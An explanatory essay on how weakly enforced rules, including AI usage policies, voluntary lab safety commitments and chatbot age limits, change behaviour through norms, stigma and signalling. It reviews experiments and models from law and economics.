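# The norm-setting effects of AI safety rules that cannot be fully enforced

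## Rules without full enforcement, and what it means to change a norm

Many rules about artificial intelligence (AI) have little punishment behind them. Companies publish terms of use for their chatbots, developers promise governments that they will take precautions, and some services turn away anyone under 18, but nobody can catch everyone who breaks these rules. Legal scholars have long asked whether such rules change what people do. They use the term "expressive effect of law" for a change in behaviour caused by a rule's message, beyond the effect of its punishment. A popular explanation is that the rule shifts a social norm, so that people comply because of what they believe others do or think. But people may also comply without any change in norms, because they still fear getting caught or because the rule made the forbidden thing harder to get.

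Bans on student cheating with chatbots are an everyday example of rules that cannot be fully enforced. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "academic dishonesty", and a user who breaks the rules may lose access. OpenAI monitors use, but the cheating happens later and in private. A request for an essay on the causes of the First World War looks the same whether the student means to study from it or to hand it in.

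Promises by developers have a different weakness, which is that breaking them may carry no penalty. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation. The one-page text states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. An auditor can reveal a breach, but fining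 the company would still require some other law.

Age limits are hard to enforce because it is difficult to know who is using a chatbot. Anthropic has the strictest approach of those compared in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (Koh, 2026). It requires every user to register, analyses their activity and disables accounts that it judges to belong to under-18s. Such judgements can be wrong. OpenAI also estimates which accounts likely belong to minors (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026), and its system mistook minors for adults in roughly 12 per cent of cases, according to The Decoder, a technology news site citing a Wall Street Journal report. Google's Gemini lets people start a conversation without an account.

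### Norms as beliefs about other people

The word "norm" has two ordinary meanings, a regularity in what people do and an obligation to do something, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion. Robert Cooter, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the difference in *Expressive Law and Economics* (1998). He writes that men take off their hats in a boiler room because it is hot, and in church because they ought to.

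Whether a person obeys a rule usually depends on what they believe others approve of or what they believe others do. Beliefs about what others approve or disapprove of are called injunctive norms, and beliefs about what others actually do are called descriptive norms. A student may believe that most classmates look down on handing in a chatbot's essay, but also that most of them have done it. These beliefs pull the student in opposite directions, and either may be mistaken.

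Some writers require more than a belief for something to count as a norm. *Norms in Law and Economics* reserves the word for regularities that rest at least partly on approval or disapproval, and uses "convention" for a regularity that nobody has moral feelings about. Cooter's definition is stricter still, requiring that almost everyone agree on the obligation and that the agreement affect what they do. Even on that definition, a law can create a norm without changing anybody's private values. For example, travellers in an airport may always have disliked smoke but kept quiet about it. If a no-smoking sign gives them the confidence to complain, and smokers expect the complaint, there is a new norm even though nobody's tastes have changed.

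### What a small chance of punishment is worth

The expected sanction is the penalty for breaking a rule multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Suppose a town fines dog owners 25 dollars for leaving a mess on the pavement, and one offence in a hundred leads to a ticket:

25 dollars × 0.01 = 0.25 dollars

Each offence then costs the owner 25 cents on average. Many owners would pay more than that to avoid picking up after their dogs, so if nearly all of them clean up, they probably have some reason other than the fine.

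Berkeley is a real example of this case. Cooter (2000) reports in *Three Effects of Social Norms on Law* that the pavements there became much cleaner after the town council required owners to clean up after their dogs, even though officials never issued a citation. Cooter attributes the change to residents complaining more readily once they had an ordinance to point to, and to owners anticipating those complaints. This is plausible, but the evidence is an anecdote, with no count of the mess before and after and no comparison with a town that passed no such rule.

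A lack of tickets also doesn't show that owners have no fear of them, because owners are deterred by the risk they perceive. An owner who reads a new sign and guesses that the risk is one in five faces an expected fine of 5 dollars, whatever the police are doing. Owners can also fear a fine less than the actual risk warrants. Nadler's *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups* cites work suggesting that a perceived chance of detection below some threshold can stop mattering altogether. Official records of punishment are therefore a poor guide to how much fear remains, and a researcher who wants to rule fear out has to ask people what they expect.

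### Dividing up the effect of a rule

A rule can affect behaviour in four broad ways. The table illustrates them with an imaginary 15-year-old and a chatbot that has just closed to under-18s.

| Channel | What moves the person | The 15-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sanction | The penalty, multiplied by the chance of receiving it | The company may delete the account, with months of saved chats |
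| Access cost | Added time, money or trouble, apart from any punishment | Signing up now takes a borrowed identity document |
| Information about danger | What the rule leads people to conclude about the risk of the act | A parent decides that chatbots may be bad for teenagers |
| Norm effects | Beliefs about what others do, approve of or will reproach | Friends have left the service, or would find it embarrassing to be on it |

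Norm effects centre on people's beliefs about what others think and do. They also include esteem and stigma, the good or bad opinions people form of someone they see keeping or breaking a rule. Another norm effect is bystander enforcement, which is reproach, refusal or reporting by private people rather than officials. For example, a teacher might see the chatbot on a phone and ring the parents.

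The norm effect is narrower than the expressive effect. The parent in the table responds to the rule's message, which counts towards its expressive effect, but may not care what the neighbours think. Nadler makes the same point with a new law requiring seat belts. A driver can learn from it both what legislators know about the risk of going unbelted and what fellow citizens think of people who do it. A rise in belt use after the law could come from either lesson or from police enforcement.

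Nadler's own list, taken from the legal scholar Richard McAdams, is slightly different: sanctions, legitimacy, coordination and information. Coordination, where a law changes what people expect others to do, is a norm effect. Information divides into information about danger and information about other people's attitudes. Legitimacy, the sense that an authority has a right to be obeyed, has no row in the table. Somebody who complies for that reason alone would do so without considering other people's behaviour, so their deference belongs to the expressive effect but not to the norm effect. Nadler finds some evidence that legitimacy can produce compliance by itself, though less than for the claim that fair procedures make authorities seem legitimate. Guilt is also hard to classify, because a person who has internalised an obligation will keep to it when nobody is watching, even if they first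 learned it from other people's disapproval.

Frederick Schauer disputes the separation of disapproval from punishment. Schauer, whose 2015 book *The Force of Law* Nadler reviews alongside one by McAdams, holds that people mostly do what they want or think right unless an external force stops them. When a law works by prompting social disapproval, he sees the state "outsourcing its coercive power to private actors". Nadler answers that if social pressure is coercion, then so is most of social life, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. The dispute hardly affects the accounting, which lists a smoker stubbing out a cigarette because a stranger glared under norm effects on either view.

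Schauer makes a stronger point about people who think a law is wrong, arguing that there is no evidence that they willingly set aside their own judgement to obey it. Nadler thinks this is probably true, and gives the example of a parent who is convinced that a mandatory vaccine is dangerous and complies only under threat. But Nadler replies that such conflicts are rare compared with ordinary cases, in which people have no strong opinion and simply want to do things properly. AI rules will apply to both sorts of people. A student who wants to know how much help from a chatbot is allowed resembles Nadler's ordinary case, while one who sees nothing wrong with a machine-written essay is closer to the parent.

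### "Mainly through norms" is a claim about shares

The debate is over how much compliance penalties motivate, and hardly anyone answers all or none. In *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, a review of the same two books, Rasmusen (2015) observes that nobody believes penalties motivate all compliance, and questions whether they are even the typical motive.

Suppose that 100 people a day smoke in an airport terminal before a ban and 20 do after it, a drop of 80. The claim that the ban works mainly through norms means that more than 40 of those 80 people stopped because of what they believed about other people. Evidence that norms influenced some people, or that compliance was high and fines were few, would not establish this.

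Measuring one channel's share requires changing that channel while holding the others fixed. If the airport removes its guards but leaves the signs up, and the number of smokers rises from 20 to 30, active enforcement accounted for 10 of the 80, provided the smokers noticed that the guards had gone. A terminal that broadcasts the same health warnings without a ban gives some idea of the danger channel's effect. A product that becomes harder to buy for reasons unrelated to any rule, such as a shop closing, is a useful comparison for access cost. If the rule works through norms, beliefs about other people should shift, ideally before conduct does, and compliance should be higher where others can see it.

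The effect of a rule that remains after subtracting the effect of punishment includes deference to the law, new knowledge of danger, added inconvenience and any fear of punishment that persists after enforcement ends, so it can't all be attributed to norms.

Another difficulty is that the separate effects of the channels may not add up to the total effect. Nadler notes that the influences on a person can interact, since someone's own moral hesitation about a crime may derive partly from knowing how seriously the law treats it. In the terminal example, suppose that signs alone would have removed 10 smokers, guards alone another 10, and both together 80, because travellers dare to object only when a guard stands nearby. Removing either measure would then bring back 70 of the 80 smokers, so each seems to account for nearly all of the effect, and the two figures sum to 140. No experiment can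 find the true split between signs and guards in such a case, because none exists. One can still ask how much of the effect would survive without the guards, which is usually the more practical question for a rule that nobody can fully police.

Statistics on deterrence need similar care. Nadler reports a 1993 finding that differences in the expected likelihood and severity of punishment explain only 5 per cent of the variance in illegal drug use. This is good evidence that perceptions of punishment do little to distinguish users from non-users, but weak evidence about what would happen if the penalties disappeared, because variance measures differences between people. If everybody feared the police equally, fear would explain none of the variance, even if it were keeping millions of people away from drugs.

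### Where the idea came from

Roman lawyers called a statute a *lex imperfecta* if it forbade or discouraged an act but set no penalty and left the act legally valid, though the exact use of the term is somewhat disputed. McGinn (2015), in *The Expressive Function of Law and the Lex Imperfecta*, argues that the Romans implicitly understood the expressive function of law and used it successfully.

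The modern discussion owes much to Cass Sunstein's 1996 article *On the Expressive Function of Law*, which treated changing norms as something legislators might do deliberately. Cooter's 1998 paper supplied an economic mechanism. When only one level of compliance is stable, Cooter argues, an unenforced law brings "modest benefits at best", and none if nobody respects the law. But if widespread obedience and widespread disobedience can each sustain themselves, an announcement alone may move people from one to the other. Cooter suggested that smoking bans in American airports had worked this way, apparently without any official enforcement. Two years later Cooter conceded that people in France often flouted similar bans, presumably because fewer of them had internalized the norm. Cooter also wrote that many laws are effective because they combine expression and coercion. In 2000 McAdams published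 two further accounts. One treats law as a focal point, a signal that helps people predict one another's conduct, and the other treats legislation as evidence of what the public approves of.

All of these theories make a causal claim, that a law's message changes what people do. A separate tradition makes a moral claim, that the message matters in itself. Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes argued in 2000 that a state can wrong people by the attitude its laws express towards them, even if nobody's behaviour changes. People often make both claims in public argument. A university may forbid chatbot-written essays partly to reduce cheating and partly to put on record that it thinks them dishonest. If half the students in a survey admitted to ignoring the ban, that would be some evidence that it had failed to reduce cheating, though not conclusive without knowing how many would have cheated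 otherwise. It would not weaken the university's second reason for the ban. The evidence on seat belts, smoking, drinking and social media bears only on the causal claim.

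## How a rule changes the esteem attached to an act

People often follow a rule partly because of how breaking it would look to others. In *Laws and Norms*, Bénabou and Tirole (2025) combine this motive with conscience, punishment and what people give up by complying in a model of compliance. They assume that people differ in how much they care about others, and that everyone judges this from conduct because nobody can observe it directly. Classmates who know that a student wrote an essay without a chatbot may therefore think better of the student's character.

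### The decision to comply

In simplified form, a person in the model complies if

v − c + y + m(E[v | comply] − E[v | break]) ≥ 0

The symbols have these meanings:

- v is the person's intrinsic motive, meaning how much they want to comply for its own sake or for the sake of others. It varies from person to person, and only the person knows it.
- c is the cost of complying in time, money, effort or forgone pleasure.
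- y is the material incentive to comply. If the rule carries a fine, y is the expected sanction that the person avoids.
- m is the weight of reputation. It rises with the visibility of the act and with how much people care about being well thought of.
- E[v | comply] is the average v of people who comply, which is what onlookers will assume about anyone they see complying. E[v | break] is the same average for people who break the rule.

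The difference between the two averages is the esteem gap. In the full model, v is multiplied by a term that can grow with the harm the act does to others, so news of a danger can strengthen the intrinsic motive. Fines change y. Barriers to access change c, because compliance is relatively easier when the forbidden thing is more trouble to do. Norms act through the last term, which also depends on how many people break the rule, because that affects what breaking it reveals about someone.

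Suppose 100 students could each hand in a chatbot's essay. Their values of v run evenly from 0 to 1, the burden of writing one's own essay is c = 0.9, and there is no penalty for cheating, so y = 0. Students with higher v are more willing to comply, so those above some cutoff write their own essays and those below it don't. If the cutoff is 0.7, the honest students have an average v of 0.85 and the others an average of 0.35, which makes the esteem gap 0.5. The gap is the same at any other cutoff, because the upper average is always halfway between the cutoff and 1, and the lower average is always halfway between 0 and the cutoff.

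With m = 0.4, a good reputation is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to each student. A student then complies if v is at least 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and 30 of the 100 do. With m = 1, reputation is worth 0.5, the cutoff falls to 0.4, and 60 students comply. The students' consciences are the same in both cases, and there is no fine in either.

A rule should be credited only with the change it causes. Suppose m was already 0.4 before the school banned chatbot essays, and the ban raised it to 1 by making classmates more watchful. Compliance then rises from 30 students to 60, so the norm effect of the ban is 30 students. Of the original 30, only the 10 with v of at least 0.9 would have complied with no reputation at stake. The other 20 complied because they cared about their classmates' opinion, but that was already true before the ban.

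A penalty can produce the same result. If m stays at 0.4 and the school adds an expected sanction worth 0.3, the cutoff is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4, and 60 students again comply.

### Why secrecy weakens the effect

Because m multiplies the esteem gap, contempt for cheats does not deter cheating when nobody can identify them. For a student who generates an essay alone and hands it in as original work, m is close to zero, even if everyone in the class despises the practice. With m that low, compliance in the example falls to 10 students. Undetected cheats also receive the esteem meant for honest students.

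In the model, reputation can matter in private only if people also judge their own character by their conduct, a possibility that Bénabou and Tirole note. The esteem gap is then the gap between pride and shame, and its effect depends on how well a person remembers the act, as its effect with an audience depends on how visible the act is.

An authority can also change visibility directly. A school that asks students to defend their essays aloud makes dependence on a chatbot easier to spot, which raises m even if the school never punishes anyone. The requirement would probably also raise the fear of punishment.

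### Pressure is weakest when both choices are common

Intrinsic motivation probably isn't spread evenly across people. Bénabou and Tirole concentrate on a single-peaked distribution, which they consider the most natural case, with many people of middling motivation and few at either extreme. With this distribution, the esteem gap depends on how many people comply. The table shows the gap for a population in which v has a triangular distribution from 0 to 1, peaking at 0.5.

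| Share who comply | Average v of those who comply | Average v of those who break the rule | Esteem gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| 92% | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 8% | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 2% | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

When 98 per cent of people comply, onlookers learn almost nothing about a person from compliance, but anyone who breaks the rule must be among the worst 2 per cent. Most of the pressure to comply is therefore stigma, as in Bénabou and Tirole's example of not mistreating one's family. When only 2 per cent do something, such as donating a kidney to a stranger, abstaining carries no shame and the pressure comes from the honour of being exceptional. At 50 per cent, onlookers learn only which half of the population someone belongs to, and the difference in esteem between those who act and those who don't is at its smallest.

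This result depends on how v is distributed. If many people had a high v, many had a low v and few were in between, the gap would be largest somewhere in the middle. If v is evenly distributed, as in the essay example, the gap does not change.

The same reasoning implies that a small fine has more effect when most people already follow the rule. Each person the fine persuades to comply then leaves a smaller and worse group of rule-breakers, which increases the stigma of breaking the rule and persuades others to comply. When few people comply, each new complier makes compliance a little less admirable, which reduces the incentive for others. In the table's population with m = 1, a small fine lowers the cutoff by about 1.6 times its own size where 92 per cent comply, but by only about 0.7 times its size where 8 per cent do, so it persuades roughly twice as many people where compliance is high.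 Bénabou and Tirole conclude that even symbolic fines can change behaviour a great deal when compliance takes little effort and is easy to observe.

They also work out how large the incentive should be. If penalties cost nothing to impose, the best penalty equals the harm done to others minus the incentive that reputation already provides, so it is largest where keeping and breaking the rule are both common. By this logic, an authority that wants people to buy electric cars should raise its subsidy at first and lower it later. Early buyers are admired and the last holdouts face disapproval, but when both choices are common, people pay little attention to what a neighbour drives. This is awkward for weakly enforced rules, because public opinion helps least where penalties would be most useful.

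Bénabou and Tirole describe field evidence that fits this part of the model, from a 2021 study by Ruixue Jia and Torsten Persson. The study looked at Chinese couples with a father from the Han majority and a mother from a minority. These couples choose their child's official ethnicity, and a strong norm favours the father's. When the government gradually introduced benefits for minority children, the share of couples choosing the mother's ethnicity rose most in places where more couples had followed the norm. Stigma can thus amplify an incentive to break a norm as well as one to keep it.

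Local taxes in Britain provide another test. About 97 per cent of people paid them before the government switched to an unpopular poll tax in 1990. Evasion then rose to about 15 per cent, and it was still above its old level in 2009, long after the poll tax had ended. Timothy Besley, Anders Jensen and Persson attribute the slow recovery to a weakened norm, since evading tax looks less shameful once many others have done it. Places with a larger initial revolt also remained less compliant, even after the researchers controlled for many economic and political factors. The timing fits the model, but also the simpler explanation that people learned during the revolt that they could get away with not paying.

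If reputation matters enough, these feedbacks can produce Cooter's case, in which high and low compliance can each sustain themselves. Bénabou and Tirole exclude this case from most of their analysis by assuming that m, the weight on reputation, is not too large. In their main results, a rule may amplify a change in behaviour, but it does not move a whole population from one stable level of compliance to another.

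### How drawing a line creates stigma

Measuring the esteem gap directly would help separate norms from fear, and Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), in *Law and Norms*, found a way to do this for laws that set a numerical limit. Their theory adapts the esteem model to cases such as two drivers with blood alcohol contents of 0.079 and 0.081 per cent. The danger is practically the same, so without a law onlookers would have no reason to think much worse of the second driver. A legal limit of 0.08 per cent gives them a reason, because the second driver has risked a fine and a criminal record for the same journey home, and people willing to do that are probably less considerate on average.

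Friends may know about the drive anyway, but a conviction also creates a criminal record that future employers and other strangers can see. The prospect of their disapproval deters some people, so those who still go ahead look worse, even to friends who witnessed the drive. The law can therefore cause a sudden drop in esteem at a point where the harm increases only slightly. This effect doesn't depend on the law teaching people anything new about the danger or about public opinion, which the model deliberately leaves out.

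An appendix to Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger's 2021 working paper illustrates this with a numerical example. People's concern for others is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the forbidden act brings a gain of 1, the penalty is 0.05, and half of all offenders are convicted. Half the population would take an opportunity just inside the legal limit, but only 30 per cent would take one just outside it. Those 30 per cent are the least considerate people, so friends' esteem for those who take the opportunity falls by 0.1 at the legal limit. The total drop is 0.275 when the esteem of strangers who may learn of a conviction is included. Esteem would still drop if the penalty were zero, because a conviction record alone would lower people's esteem for offenders.

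### Judgements on either side of the law

To test whether people's judgements show such a drop, the researchers wrote short stories about people acting near a legal limit. In one, a shopkeeper sells alcohol to a youth known as a local vandal. Some participants read that the customer was 18 years and 1 month old, which made the sale legal in the UK, and others that he was 17 years and 11 months old. In other versions, he was up to four months older or younger than 18. Each participant read only one version, along with ten unrelated stories that helped disguise the study's purpose. The characters always knew the legal limit, so participants could not excuse an offence as ignorance.

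The other vignettes concerned an adult having sex with a younger person met at a party, a traveller bringing undeclared cash through customs, a woman driving home after drinking, and a woman driving on a motorway. The design depends on the assumption that, without a law, disapproval would change smoothly with age, money, alcohol or speed. It is hard to see why anyone would otherwise draw a moral line between 17 years and 11 months and 18 years and 1 month, so a sudden change at exactly 18 is good evidence that the law caused it.

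Participants rated each act on a four-point scale from "very socially appropriate" to "very socially inappropriate". To measure norms rather than private opinions, the researchers paid for accurate guesses about other people's views. Under one method, participants could win £30 by choosing the rating that most others chose. Under the other, one group gave its own opinions with no prize, and a second group could win £30 by guessing the first group's most common answer.

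The working paper covers about 5,800 people in the UK and China, while the published article covers 7,000 and adds the United States. The main UK experiment in the working paper had 1,248 participants, from one student sample and two general-population samples. The researchers scored the ratings from −1 to 1, in steps of about 0.67. The table shows how much the average UK rating fell between the nearest legal and illegal versions of each story, with the range across samples and methods. The last column summarises a parallel experiment with 248 students in China, where the legal limits differ.

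| Law | UK limit | Fall in rating at the line, UK | Effect among Chinese students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of consent | 16 years | 0.74 to 0.96 | Weaker |
| Selling alcohol to minors | 18 years | 0.86 to 1.10 | Weaker |
| Undeclared cash at customs | 10,000 euros | 0.86 to 0.97 | Strong |
| Drink driving | 0.08% blood alcohol | 0.38 to 0.61 | Not statistically significant |
| Speeding on a motorway | 70 mph | 0.27 to 0.78 | Strong |

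For alcohol, a two-month age difference across the legal line moved the average rating by between one and two steps, whereas age differences on the same side of the line hardly mattered. Ratings of driving tend to get worse with every extra mile per hour or unit of alcohol, so part of the drop at the legal limit continues that trend. After allowing for it, the researchers estimated drops of 0.46 to 0.59 for the two driving laws in the general population, roughly half the size of the drops for the other laws. Among UK students, the drop for speeding was statistically indistinguishable from zero and the drop for drink driving was only marginally significant.

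The Chinese results suggest that a law can shape opinion of speeding. They also count against the idea that this kind of stigma needs a strong legal system. The World Justice Project's 2016 Rule of Law Index ranked China 80th of 113 countries and the UK 10th.

Participants might have reacted to any number a story emphasised, or assumed that legislators picked 18 because alcohol is suddenly more harmful below that age. They could also have used legality to coordinate on the same answer and win the prize. To check, Lane and colleagues ran the experiment again with 1,554 people and added a placebo threshold to each story. The motorway story, for example, mentioned a petition claiming that speeds were appropriate only up to 75 mph.

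Seven of the ten placebo tests (five stories with two methods each) showed no significant jump. In the customs story, one method showed a fall of 0.22 at the placebo line, compared with 0.88 at the legal line. In the speeding story, one method showed a slight rise in approval beyond the placebo line. Drink driving was the only story in which a placebo produced a drop about as large as the law's, and it did so with only one of the methods. That placebo was a limit proposed by a panel of scientists. This makes the already modest result for drink driving harder to attribute to the law, but the placebo tests support the findings on alcohol sales, consent and customs.

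A further experiment with 2,767 people tested the esteem model's central idea that people infer character from conduct. Participants judged how likely the person in the story was to keep a promise to a friend, return excess change to a cashier, or volunteer for a charity. They thought worse of the lawbreaker's character, especially honesty and trustworthiness. For consent, alcohol and customs, crossing the legal threshold lowered ratings of honesty by 0.54 to 0.68, trustworthiness by 0.44 to 0.61, and altruism by 0.24 to 0.34. The drops were mostly smaller for the driving offences, and the drop in trustworthiness for drink driving was not statistically significant.

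These findings don't rule out a general norm against breaking any law, which might explain why a lawbreaker seems untrustworthy. But Lane and colleagues argue that such a norm would produce a similar drop for every law, so it cannot by itself explain why the results for alcohol sales and speeding differed so much in Britain.

### Stigma depends partly on enforcement

In the model of Lane and colleagues, people lose less esteem for breaking a law when enforcement is weak, so norms do not make up for the missing enforcement. Breaking a law reveals less about a person when the risk is low, and fewer strangers hear about it. In their numerical example, lowering only the chance of conviction from 50 per cent to 10 per cent shrinks the total drop in esteem from 0.275 to about 0.04. At 1 per cent the drop is about 0.004, and at zero it disappears.

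An unenforced rule can still create stigma, because people may learn from it about a danger or about what their neighbours think, even if nobody is convicted. But the stigma of having defied a rule at personal risk arises only if breaking the rule carries some risk. Many private rules on AI create little of this stigma, because a company that closes a user's account normally doesn't tell the user's friends or future employers.

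Lane and colleagues found some support for the prediction that people attach less stigma to an offence if they think the police tolerate it, but they describe this evidence as weaker than their evidence for two other explanations. British participants thought that illegal speeding and drink driving were relatively hard to measure accurately and relatively likely to happen by accident, and those who believed this of an offence generally showed a smaller drop at the legal threshold. Both beliefs make a conviction a poorer guide to character. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so people who hold them may also differ in other ways.

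A law that many people are willing to break can still have considerable expressive power, because in the model the size of the drop in esteem does not depend only on their number. In the original example, 30 per cent would break the law by a small margin, and total esteem drops by 0.275. If people's concern for others runs from 0.3 to 1.05 instead, only 20 per cent would break it, yet the drop is smaller, at about 0.24. If it runs from 0 to 1.2, about 8 per cent would break the law and the drop is larger, at about 0.43. The drop depends on how the people willing to cross the line compare with those who would stop just short of it and with the population at large. A survey that found widespread cheating with chatbots would therefore not by itself show that a ban had failed to attach stigma to it.

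### From judgements to conduct

Lane and colleagues measured participants' opinions of behaviour in stories, but did not have them decide whether to sell alcohol or slow down themselves. Their results therefore bear on the esteem gap in the compliance rule, but not on m or c. A shopkeeper who knows that the whole town would condemn selling alcohol to a 17-year-old may still do it if the shop is empty. Even a large drop in approval therefore cannot be converted into a number of sales prevented, and we need separate evidence to establish whether a drinking age reduces drinking.

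The design may also miss part of a law's influence, because it measures only the jump at the limit. Lane and colleagues give the example of drivers who think 74 mph is acceptable when the limit is 70, but might not if it fell to 65. The law would then have changed opinion of speeds well away from the limit, and the size of the jump would not reflect that change.

Studies of behaviour often have the opposite weakness. Patricia Funk found in 2007 that turnout fell after four Swiss cantons abolished compulsory voting, although the fine for not voting had mostly been less than a dollar. A fine that small can hardly have driven many people to vote. But as Lane and colleagues point out, Funk did not measure norms, so it is unclear whether the people who stopped voting had cared about their neighbours' opinion or had felt bound by the law.

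## What a rule tells people about danger and about other people's views

A traveller who sees a new ban on smoking in airports may conclude that most people dislike smoke, or that breathing it is more dangerous than they had thought. Lane and colleagues deliberately left both inferences out of their model, but other theories of expressive law rely on them.

A smoker who learns that other people disapprove of smoking may put out a cigarette, but mostly where they can see. Knowing that smoke harms others also gives a considerate smoker a reason to stop at home, when the only other person in the room is a sleeping baby.

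### Laws as evidence of public opinion

Richard McAdams's attitudinal theory starts from the fact that politicians want to win elections, so they try to find out what voters approve of and tend to pass laws that fit. Ordinary citizens know the views of their friends and relatives but can be badly wrong about everyone else's. When a city council bans smoking in restaurants, smokers may infer that more people object to smoke than they had realised, and may expect hostile looks even in a restaurant that no inspector visits.

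This works only if the smoker had underestimated the disapproval, so a ban that confirms what everyone already knew would have little effect of this kind. An opinion poll could correct the same mistake. But *Can Laws Send the Right Message* (Roy, 2025) reports that McAdams considers laws the better source, because polls are less frequent and less up to date. McAdams also thinks local laws probably reflect people's attitudes better than national ones.

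### Laws as evidence of harm

Dharmapala and McAdams (2003) argue in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem and the Expressive Function of Law* that a law can be evidence of harm even if no legislator knows more about the subject than the average citizen. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, if each legislator has some private information, is more likely to be right than wrong, and votes honestly, the majority is right more often than any one member.

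Suppose 11 councillors vote on whether to ban a product, and each has a 60 per cent chance of judging correctly whether it is harmful. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 75.3 per cent of the time. With 101 councillors, the figure is about 98 per cent. A resident who thought there was a 30 per cent chance of harm, and who then hears that the 11 councillors have voted for a ban, should revise that estimate to

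(0.3 × 0.753) / (0.3 × 0.753 + 0.7 × 0.247) = 0.57

If the council rejects the ban, the same calculation gives 12 per cent. These figures depend heavily on the councillors forming their judgments independently. If all 11 relied on the same consultant's report, their votes together would provide little more evidence than a single vote.

Few people reason this way, according to *Is there an "informative" function of law?* (Tena-Sánchez and León, 2018), which tested the theory in an online experiment with 505 people. Participants read that three studies had linked LED lights to eye damage and that a fourth had found no real evidence of it. Most of them also learned that a "legislative body" of randomly chosen participants had passed or rejected a ban on the lights. In some versions, these legislators voted without seeing a conclusive report and earned money for predicting its findings. In others,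 they had already seen the report. Participants then rated the risk of cataracts from exposure on a scale from 1 (no added risk) to 5.

The average danger rating was 1.73 among people who heard of no vote, 1.97 after a ban by blind legislators and 1.98 after a ban by informed ones, but neither increase was statistically significant. The effect of a ban reached significance only when the researchers pooled the two groups, and then narrowly and in a one-sided test. This is weak evidence that a ban makes people think an act slightly more dangerous. The nearly identical ratings after the two bans suggest that participants gave no extra weight to legislators who had read the report, so it is unclear why the ban affected them at all. Rejecting the ban did not reassure participants, although the average was already so close to the bottom of the scale that it had little room to fall.

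### What people infer from the size of a penalty

People may also draw conclusions from the size of a penalty. Bénabou and Tirole extend their model of compliance to a lawmaker who knows something that citizens don't, and who sets the incentive to comply knowing that citizens will infer something from it. Whether the incentive should be weaker or stronger than usual depends on what the lawmaker knows.

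A lawmaker may know better than citizens do how willing people generally are to do the right thing. Where nearly everyone pays their taxes, the stigma of evasion is already strong, so a light penalty is enough. Citizens who see a light penalty can infer that almost everybody pays, which makes evasion look even more disreputable. A heavy penalty would suggest that cheating is common. The lawmaker should therefore choose a softer law than if citizens already knew how willing others were to comply.

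Now suppose the lawmaker knows how much harm an act does and citizens don't. More harmful acts warrant heavier penalties, so citizens take a heavy penalty as a sign of serious harm. Those who care about others then hold back to avoid causing that harm. In this case the law should be tougher than if citizens already knew how harmful the act was.

Both results depend on incentives being costly to provide. If incentives cost nothing, the lawmaker could set them at whatever level produced the right amount of compliance, and would gain nothing by raising or lowering them to influence people's beliefs.

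The message also has to be credible, since a lawmaker in a dishonest society might choose a light penalty to make people look honest. In the basic version of the model, the incentive is a reward for complying, and cutting the reward saves more money where more people collect it. A lawmaker whose citizens are mostly willing to comply therefore gains more from a light incentive, so choosing one is a believable sign of that willingness. This reasoning doesn't hold when few people comply. Lawmakers also can't use penalties to reveal how closely people watch one another. They all want citizens to feel watched and have the same reason to pretend, so citizens can't learn from the penalty how closely they are watched.

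Bénabou and Tirole describe a 2013 experiment that illustrates how a heavy penalty can make people expect less of others. Pairs of players faced large sanctions for shirking on a joint task. When the experimenter imposed the sanctions, players worked harder and expected their partners to do the same. But when a third party who had watched the previous round chose to impose them, players who had been working hard became pessimistic about their partners and reduced their effort.

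Applied to AI, this reasoning suggests that people may take a weak rule about a danger as a sign that the danger is small. If officials warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe but set no penalty for ignoring the precautions, the public may wonder whether they believe their own warning. This is an inference from the model, and these experiments did not test it on AI. People could also read the same rule as a sign that developers will take precautions without being forced. Which way they read it probably depends on what they are unsure about. Students have a fair idea of what is wrong with cheating but may be unsure how many classmates do it. Most people know little about how dangerous advanced AI is, so they are more likely to treat the rule as evidence about the danger.

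The inference is weaker when the penalty is missing for another obvious reason, such as that a president can't create new offences without Congress. Even a rule without a penalty may worry people more than no rule would. In the LED experiment, rejecting a ban did not reassure people, so a mild rule may not reassure them either.

### A small fine that worked only after a vote

An experiment with money at stake shows how much a rule's effect can depend on where the rule comes from. In *Why People Obey the Law*, Tyran and Feld (2002) had 102 students at the University of St. Gallen play a game in anonymous groups of three. Each student received 20 points, worth about 45 cents apiece, to keep or pay into a common pot. Every point in the pot paid half a point to each member, so each point contributed benefited the group but cost the contributor half a point. If all three paid in everything, each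 ended up with 30 points, compared with 20 if nobody contributed.

The rule required students to contribute all their points, and anyone who held some back was fined either 4 or 14 points. A student gained 10 points by keeping everything, so only the 14-point fine made breaking the rule unprofitable. The experimenter imposed the rules on 42 of the students, while the other 60 voted on them. The table shows the average contribution as a share of the maximum.

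| Fine | Imposed by the experimenter | Accepted in a vote | Rejected in a vote, so no fine applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | | |
| 4 points | 38% | 64% | 22% |
| 14 points | 93% | 96% | 15% |

The small fine had no statistically significant effect when it was imposed, although an experiment with 42 students could easily have missed a modest effect. The same fine was much more effective when the group had voted for it. The fine's size cannot explain this difference. Nor can the groups that accepted the fine simply have had more generous members, because students who had voted against it contributed 68 per cent if it passed and 23 per cent if it failed, much like those who had voted for it.

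Tyran and Feld attribute the effect to what a vote reveals about the other players. Students expected the other two to contribute about 25 per cent of their points if neither had voted for the rule, and about 95 per cent if both had. Those who expected more from others also tended to give more, though some may have assumed that others were like them. The study therefore measured a descriptive norm, but not approval. Because students played only once and anonymously, fear of shaming could not have influenced them.

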